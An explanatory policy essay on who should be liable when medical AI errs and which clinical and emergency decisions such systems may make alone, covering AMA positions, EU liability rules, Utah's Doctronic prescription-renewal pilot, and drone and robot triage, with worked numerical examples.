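But the AMA represents doctors, and protecting them both when they follow advice and when they reject it could leave some patients with nobody to sue. For example, a doctor might dismiss the software's correct warning of a heart attack without examining the patient. The product worked, and the hospital may not have required its use, so if the law shielded the doctor, the family would get nothing. A narrower law could avoid this by providing that rejecting advice is not negligent in itself, while leaving doctors liable for careless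 examinations. Similarly, "used as intended" shouldn't protect a doctor who ignored obvious signs that the software was wrong.

The rule about compulsory tools also needs a broad definition of "required". In the example from Giorgetti and colleagues, the hospital might tell doctors that the software was optional but give them more patients than they could see without it. A court that looked only at the written policy would miss that the doctors had to use the software in practice.

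The AMA had prepared for the vote with guidance in October. The guidance, which isn't binding, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Another AMA framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). If a hospital has promised to cover a developer's legal costs, the hospital may end up paying when a patient successfully sues the developer, and the developer has less reason to improve its product.

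Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well the systems perform, because opaque software makes faults hard for hospitals to find. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring requirements that don't reflect a product's risk. These positions mainly concern regulation, but they also affect lawsuits, because patients will find it harder to prove that a product fails repeatedly if nobody monitors it after its sale.

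Hospitals are also in dispute with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anderson said that healthcare providers are liable in most states, and that hospitals fear agents might act outside the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' records. A hospital that can't see or restrict what an agent does is poorly placed to prevent the harm for which it would have to pay.

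### The new rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider whether a product can continue to learn. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale. Older triage software can still fall under the 1985 rules, which were written with physical goods in mind.

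The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the man's family presented a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

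These rules help most when information is missing, but the family would still have to persuade the court that a defect was likely. A missed heart attack might not be enough if the developer showed that its software missed fewer than dispatchers did. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The directive covers only manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain, so a claim against a hospital for misusing software that has no defect still depends mostly on national law.

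In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Berz points out that the drafters saw no special difficulty in cases where a doctor acts on AI advice. Even if the EU had adopted the directive, it might therefore have done little for many patients harmed by advisory systems.

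*Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, Spanish Bioethics Committee and Italian Committee for Bioethics, 2026) describes three models for national laws. Under a reliance model, doctors aren't liable for following trustworthy AI, which encourages its use but may also encourage too much trust. Under a deviance model, doctors are fully liable for every decision, including the decision to rely on AI, which may discourage them from using helpful tools. Under a neutral model, a fund pays patients, and no one has to determine who was at fault.

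The councils expect most countries to combine these models. They recommend that the hospital should normally be liable for harm that depends on how its AI system worked, whether or not the patient can prove carelessness. The hospital could then recover money from the manufacturer, but from a doctor only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. This would give the patient one obvious defendant and leave the hospital and the manufacturer to settle any dispute about the software.

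The councils also want to broaden what counts as a defect in medical AI. Product liability law has traditionally treated a defect as a lack of safety, but a diagnostic system that overlooks a tumour may be inaccurate without being dangerous in the usual sense. They would count a failure to reach the expected accuracy as a defect, which they acknowledge would be a major change. Courts would need to know what accuracy to expect. A system advertised as finding 95% of tumours should count as defective if it finds only 80%, but a single missed tumour doesn't show which rate is correct.

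In Italy, a 2025 law reserves the final decision for a health professional, who remains ultimately responsible even when AI works with some autonomy. The councils also want humans to make all final decisions about diagnosis and treatment. This rule is easy to apply when software only advises. But if software reports an X-ray as normal without human review, the law would hold a doctor responsible for a decision the doctor never made. Making the hospital pay would spare the doctor most of the cost, but the law would still wrongly treat the decision as the doctor's.

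### Clinician, institution, developer or fund?

A liability rule should give the party that can prevent an error a reason to do so, and it should compensate injured patients without years of litigation. The options differ in how well they meet these two goals.

| Who pays first | What they can do to prevent errors | Ability to pay | What it means for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Catch some errors, given enough time and information | Usually insured, up to a limit | Must prove carelessness, which is hard if nobody reviewed the case |
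| Institution | Choose and test the tool, set staffing, monitor results | Usually insured or publicly funded | One obvious defendant, and no need to prove carelessness if liability is strict |
| Developer | Improve the design, warn users, correct faults everywhere | Ranges from very large companies to start-ups that may close | Must usually prove a defect, though new European rules help |
| No-fault fund | Little directly, but it can collect data and charge riskier products more | Depends on contributions | Widest access, often with smaller payments |

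Clinicians should be liable for their own carelessness, but they are a poor choice to pay most of the damages for software errors. They can't correct the model, and a clinician who never saw the case could not have helped the patient.

The case for holding developers liable is strongest when their software acts alone. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening system LumineticsCore, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it properly, and it carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, has also obtained malpractice insurance. Such promises give a company a financial reason to reduce errors, and clinics can judge from them how much the company trusts its product. But a company and a clinic may still disagree about whether the clinic used the system properly. For example, the clinic may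 be at fault if LumineticsCore can't read a photograph and the clinic never arranges a specialist appointment.

Making developers pay for every error could also discourage the use of safer software. Suppose dispatchers miss 40 heart attacks a year, software would miss 20, and each miss causes a loss of $500,000. If patients can prove carelessness in only four of the dispatchers' errors, the service pays $2 million. If the developer had to compensate patients for all 20 of the software's errors, it would pay $10 million and pass the cost on to the service. The service would then save money by keeping the dispatchers, even though they miss twice as many heart attacks.

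One solution is to compensate patients in the same way whether a person or software made the mistake. New Zealand already compensates people for many injuries caused by treatment without asking who was at fault, and Sweden's patient insurance covers many avoidable injuries. If every missed heart attack in the example led to a payment, the dispatchers' errors would cost $20 million and the software's $10 million, so the software would be cheaper as well as safer. A service with a million calls a year would need $10 per call to pay for the software's errors. But such a system makes people pay for many errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and a country may prefer to spend that money on more ambulances.

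Where no such scheme exists, the councils' proposal to make the institution pay first seems the most practical for patients. The patient knows which hospital or ambulance service was involved, and that organisation chose the software and decided how much of its output staff would check. But the institution must be able to recover money from the developer when the product was at fault. If its contract gives up that right, or obliges it to cover the developer's losses, a small hospital could have to pay for a fault in software that hundreds of others use. Institutional liability would therefore work best alongside limits on those clauses and the compulsory insurance for developers that the AMA wants, since a hospital could recover very little from a bankrupt start-up.

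## What should such systems be allowed to decide alone?

A hospital or ambulance service that lets software act without review can still limit which cases the software handles, what it may do with them and how long it runs unchecked. Each limit prevents some errors but causes others or uses up time and money that automation would have saved.

### Limits on individual decisions

One way to limit such a system is to let it decide alone only in a listed set of cases. LumineticsCore, for example, looks for a single eye disease in people with diabetes. A list prevents the software from making errors in cases nobody has tested it on. But people outside the list have to wait for a clinician, even if the software would have diagnosed them correctly.

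Even a short list of decisions that software may make alone can include dangerous cases. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis without accounting for the patient's kidney failure, which would make this treatment fatal. A list that allowed software to treat sepsis would have to exclude such patients, and the software would need reliable information about each patient's kidneys.

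Another limit is one-way authority, under which software may raise a patient's priority but not lower it. In an invented example, dispatchers take 1,000 calls, of which 50 are emergencies. They mark 40 of the emergencies and 100 other calls as urgent. Software then raises the priority of six of the ten missed emergencies and 45 non-emergencies. If the software may also lower priorities, it removes 60 of the dispatchers' 100 false alarms but wrongly downgrades three emergencies.

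| | Emergencies missed | Urgent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers alone | 10 | 140 |
| Software may only raise priority | 4 | 191 |
| Software may raise or lower priority | 7 | 128 |

One-way authority catches three more emergencies than two-way authority but causes 60 more needless responses, or 20 for each extra emergency caught. It is the better limit only if missing an emergency is more than 20 times as bad as responding needlessly. It also protects a patient's rating better than their place in the queue, since raising one patient's priority can still make another wait.

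Under one-way authority, a system may not decide that a patient needs no further attention, so it saves little labour because staff still have to assess everyone. ChestLink saves radiologists' time by making that decision for some patients.

A system that abstains in doubtful cases prevents errors by passing those cases to a person. The Swedish dispatch model would have worked this way if it had been allowed to decide only when it was confident. Abstention delays decisions and takes up staff time, and it fails if the software is confidently wrong, as chatbots were about the psychiatric emergencies they missed. It also requires someone to take the case. A rural clinic that buys screening software because it has no specialist can't quickly pass a doubtful photograph to one.

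### Utah's test of staged release

In a staged release, people review every decision at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed, but the system saves little labour until people review fewer decisions. The best-documented example is a pilot in Utah, where software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions.

Prescription renewal differs from diagnosis and triage because a clinician has already identified the illness and chosen the drug, and renewing one patient's prescription doesn't make another wait longer. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to introduce an autonomous system than about whether software can safely decide who gets an ambulance.

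Utah can temporarily relax some rules for companies whose products don't fit existing law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic's software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Nolan (2026) explains in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that the software checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy, usually within 30 minutes.

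Reports put the number of permitted drugs at 190 to 192. The list excludes injections and drugs for pain and ADHD but includes psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Accounts differ more seriously on how many cases physicians must review before the software acts alone. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the first 250 patients, while Nolan reports the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. Spread across 190 drugs, 250 patients would be little more than one per drug, so reviewing 250 renewals in each category would provide much more evidence about the less common drugs. Either review could still miss a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

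In the second phase, the company will check 10% of cases, and the third phase will also rely on random sampling. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals in a year, ten of them dangerous. A 10% sample would include one of the ten on average and would have a 35% chance of including none. Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it does little to protect individual patients, who may have taken the drug before anyone checks.

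Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. The software was therefore still advisory, although early reports had said it needed no doctor. In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The table below converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
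|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate without more information | 22 |
| **Software passed the request to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought the software was too cautious | 87 |

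These figures explain why accounts of the agreement rate differ. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, counting only the first reviewer's decisions. The rate rises to 97% if either reviewer's approval is enough. But a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first questioned, so the extra review could only raise the rate. A second physician might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. Both rates are lower than the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic claimed when the pilot began.

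The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. If they saw the software's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate. A stronger test would have independent physicians decide each case without seeing the recommendation. The state has started an independent review.

The disagreements don't show that patients would have been harmed. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases it had analysed by the third month as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate", and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state's AI office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

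A company might also use such results to loosen a limit. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it had been too cautious in referring to them. That would save physicians' time but could also lead to more doubtful renewals. The state's office said it wasn't rushing to make the software less cautious.

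In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. The state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation and that the software couldn't change treatment. This addressed the concern about immediate danger but left open who would reassess patients in the later phases. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

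Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the pilot's design in *JAMA Health Forum*. She worried about "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs and eventually new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. An antibiotic prescription usually requires a diagnosis, so good results with renewals would not be enough to justify allowing new prescriptions.

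According to Stanford Law School's summary of the critique, doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. A patient who renews a blood pressure drug online might miss the visit at which a doctor would have found diabetes. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaim liability for the system, even though the company has bought malpractice insurance that covers it.

The benefits are still uncertain. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths, but the difficulties he lists include being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal wouldn't solve. The state had heard anecdotally that patients liked the system's round-the-clock service and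 choice of languages, but at three months it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### Monitoring and the off switch

A system that passes every test can still get worse later. James Hennessy, a lawyer who spoke to Managed Healthcare Executive, points out that software approved in January might work very differently by July if it updates itself. The patients can also change, as they did in emergency departments after the pandemic. Monitoring can catch these faults, but someone has to pay for the auditors, and a rare fault may harm several people before anyone can tell it from chance.

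The AMA wants regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care, with extra audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. The same rule would suit triage software, because an annual audit alone could leave a bad update in use for months.

An off switch prevents a known fault from harming more people if somebody has the authority to use it and a rule for when to do so. Suppose a service expects its software to miss 20 heart attacks a year and decides to switch it off if it misses five in any month. Even if the software were working as expected, chance would trigger that rule in more than a quarter of years. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms, but the service would take longer to react to a real fault.

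Switching the software off also requires enough people to take over. If software handles 40% of a centre's calls, turning it off gives the staff two-thirds more calls. A service that has cut staff because the software handles those calls may therefore keep a faulty system running because switching it off looks worse. Keeping extra staff, and having them practise without the software, uses up some of the savings but makes switching it off a realistic option.

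### Triage by drone and robot

Fire, gunfire or dangerous chemicals can keep medics away from injured people. In *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones* (2021), Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues designed a procedure for such situations.

A drone's loudspeaker first asks people who can walk to remain standing and the others to move if they can. The assessor then checks whether each person has major bleeding, can walk, is conscious and shows signs of life, in that order, and assigns a colour.

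| What the drone's camera shows | Colour |
|---|---|
| Major bleeding | Red (first priority) |
| Walking | Green (third priority) |
| Conscious but not walking | Yellow (second priority) |
| Unconscious, with signs of life | Red (first priority) |
| Unconscious, with no visible signs of life | Violet (no number) |

The first version of the procedure used black for the last group, as many triage systems do for people who are dead or expected to die. After comments at an international meeting, the researchers replaced it with violet because they considered it unethical to declare someone dead from a distance. Violet means that responders must check the person when they arrive. The procedure doesn't require AI, but the same limit could apply to software, which would not be allowed to declare anyone dead remotely, however high its confidence score.

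The researchers surveyed a panel of 15 experts. About nine in ten of those who answered agreed that violet should mean waiting for an in-person check, but only two-thirds agreed with assigning violet to everyone who seemed unconscious and lifeless, too few to meet the researchers' standard for agreement. After watching simulated footage, only half thought a drone was useful for seeing whether an unconscious person was breathing. This is a serious weakness, because faint breathing can be the only difference between a red casualty and a violet one.

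Violet also has no fixed place in the order of rescue. If medics always go to violet casualties last, the label works much like black. If medics go to them first, they may spend time on the dead while others bleed. The limit prevents a false declaration of death, but someone still has to decide how soon to check violet casualties.

Drone sensors may also misread casualties or miss them. Longo describes a test in which a drone's heart-rate estimates were wrong by 14.3 beats per minute overall and the method failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the readings. Longo also warns that responders may come to treat only the people the system detects as eligible for rescue. A map of casualties should therefore also mark places the drones couldn't search.

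The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested more automated systems in its three-year Triage Challenge. Half of the score in the 2026 final depended on how quickly and accurately machines located casualties and classified their injuries. The rest depended on how many severely injured people medics treated in time and on the order of evacuation. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team won with drones and robot dogs that send their assessments to medics' tablets as coloured pins on a map.

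The medics still treat the casualties and can correct the first assessment. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which a medic was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from its thigh. A person beside the casualty can respond to such a change at once, whereas the information behind a pin on a map may be several minutes old.

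In the final of DARPA's competition, the Maryland team's robots and medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half, according to *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report. But the team controlled its robots manually for nearly 40% of each run, and DARPA's programme manager said the competitors' models still needed testing on data from real trauma patients. The result is promising evidence that robots can help medics find casualties, but weaker evidence that robots could rank casualties without human help.

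*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki et al., 2025) describes a team whose robots had to report nine findings, such as severe bleeding, for each of 20 simulated casualties. In the first round, the robots' separate detectors reported only 55 of the 180 findings and got 25 right. The system abstained less often after the researchers added a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities based on experts' medical knowledge. If a camera showed an amputation, for example, the network could infer that severe bleeding was likely.

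With the network, the system reported 171 findings. Correct findings almost quadrupled to 96, but wrong ones rose from 30 to 75. A medic who sees a blank knows to check, but one who reads "no severe bleeding" may go to somebody else first. The extra findings are therefore most useful if the medic can tell which were observed and which were inferred.

The British project ATRACT leaves the final decision to medics. Its system, described in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), combines drone video with readings from chest sensors to help assess wounded soldiers. Healthy cadets acted out six behaviours, including limping, collapsing and running, and the system identified 85.7% of the test examples correctly. Nearly all the accuracy figures are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a very small test. The researchers also had to alter some of the cadets' vital-sign readings to resemble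 those of intensive care patients. Recognising a limp is much easier than judging which of two wounded people will die first, and the researchers acknowledge that the system is not yet ready for general battlefield use.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatch or triages emergency patients. Medical devices that contain AI are also high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them. The EU has postponed the main duties for both groups, to 2 December 2027 for emergency call and triage systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

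The Act doesn't forbid such systems to act alone or require a person to approve each decision. Developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee, override and stop it. Whether an ambulance service may automate a particular decision will depend partly on what counts as effective oversight.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Autonomous software can't meet this condition, because no professional reviews its output before it takes effect. Even advisory software may not meet it in an emergency, because someone with ten seconds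 to act has almost no time to check the reasons it gives.

The FDA can also approve a company's plan for future changes, so that the company doesn't need a new application for each update, but this only works for changes the company can describe beforehand. Hennessy doubts that the agency's rules suit software that keeps changing by itself as it works towards a goal. Such a system could pass its tests and then change in ways nobody tested, so a regulator has good reason to require fixed versions for decisions that could kill someone.

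### Would a ban cost lives?

In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* is most explicit about insurance, where it opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover care. It also calls for physician oversight of any use of AI in patient care.

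John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Nolan that even routine care requires the ability to recognise "when something isn't routine at all". This is the best argument for having humans make medical decisions, because a list of permitted cases can't anticipate every exception. Whyte also argued that a small error rate can harm many people if enough of them use the software. But so can a small error rate among physicians, so this argument supports a ban only if the software's errors are worse than those of the care it would replace.

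Supporters of autonomy reply that some people would otherwise get no care in time. Utah's officials hope that automated renewals will prevent gaps in treatment, especially in rural areas with too few clinicians. Suppose that 100 people in such an area have a treatable eye disease. A specialist detects 95% of the cases they examine, but only 40 of these people can get an appointment, so the specialist finds 38 cases. Software that examined all 100 and found 87 cases would more than double that number. In a city where all 100 could see the specialist, using the same software instead would leave eight more people undiagnosed.

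If a ban ignored this difference, some people could lose their sight, and in other kinds of care some could die. But the fair comparison is with the best care a service could realistically provide, which may include a doctor on a video call. If services use software as a permanent excuse not to recruit clinicians, patients in poorer areas could get worse care than necessary. A regulator could allow autonomy where there is a shortage of clinicians and require the service to show every few years that the shortage still exists.

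Mistakes are no easier to correct where clinicians are scarce. The limits on a system should therefore depend on how much time there is to check its decisions, whether anyone can undo them, and who else could make them.

| Decision | Time for a person to check | Can someone correct a mistake? | A reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a retinal photograph | Days | Often, at the next test | Decide alone on readable photographs and refer the rest |
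| Renewing a long-term medicine | Hours or days | Often, if someone notices in time | Decide alone for listed drugs after staged review |
| Sending the nearest ambulance | Seconds | Partly, by redirecting it | Act at once, with staff able to reverse it |
| Raising the priority of a suspected cardiac arrest | Seconds | Partly, but other callers may already have waited | Act alone, with a limit on extra dispatches when ambulances are scarce |
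| Sending a caller to a nurse line instead of an ambulance | Usually a minute or more | Sometimes not | Leave the decision to a dispatcher |
| Ending the search for signs of life in a casualty | Depends on access and the number of medics | No | Require a check in person |

The AMA's position is strongest in the last two rows, where a mistake can leave someone without help and a person can often make the decision. The access argument is strongest for retinal screening, because the alternative may be no test at all and a later test may still catch a mistake. Prescription renewal is less clear, because some patients could be harmed by missing a month of medicine and others by continuing it. Utah's drug list separates some of these cases, but the software also has to ask about the patient's current condition and stop if the answers are worrying.

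The need for speed is a reason to let software send an ambulance without approval, but not to let it decide against sending one. If software detects a possible cardiac arrest, the patient could die while waiting for approval, whereas a needless dispatch usually does much less harm. Referring a caller to a nurse line keeps an ambulance free but rarely has to happen within seconds, so a dispatcher usually has time to ask another question.

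A disaster with more casualties than medics is harder, because the robots' ranking largely determines who waits. Without the ranking, some people would still have to wait, since medics would go to whomever they happened to find. A reasonable compromise is to let the robots find people and suggest an order, but not remove anyone from the list. Medics should also be able to change the order when they see something the sensors missed.

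These limits need not be permanent. A service could first run a long silent trial in which dispatchers still make every decision. If the trial showed that dangerous mistakes were rare enough, the service could let the software send some callers to a nurse line without review. Agents such as Ava already make a similar decision whenever they keep a caller on a non-emergency line, so the counties that use them should find out how many of those callers turn out to need an ambulance.
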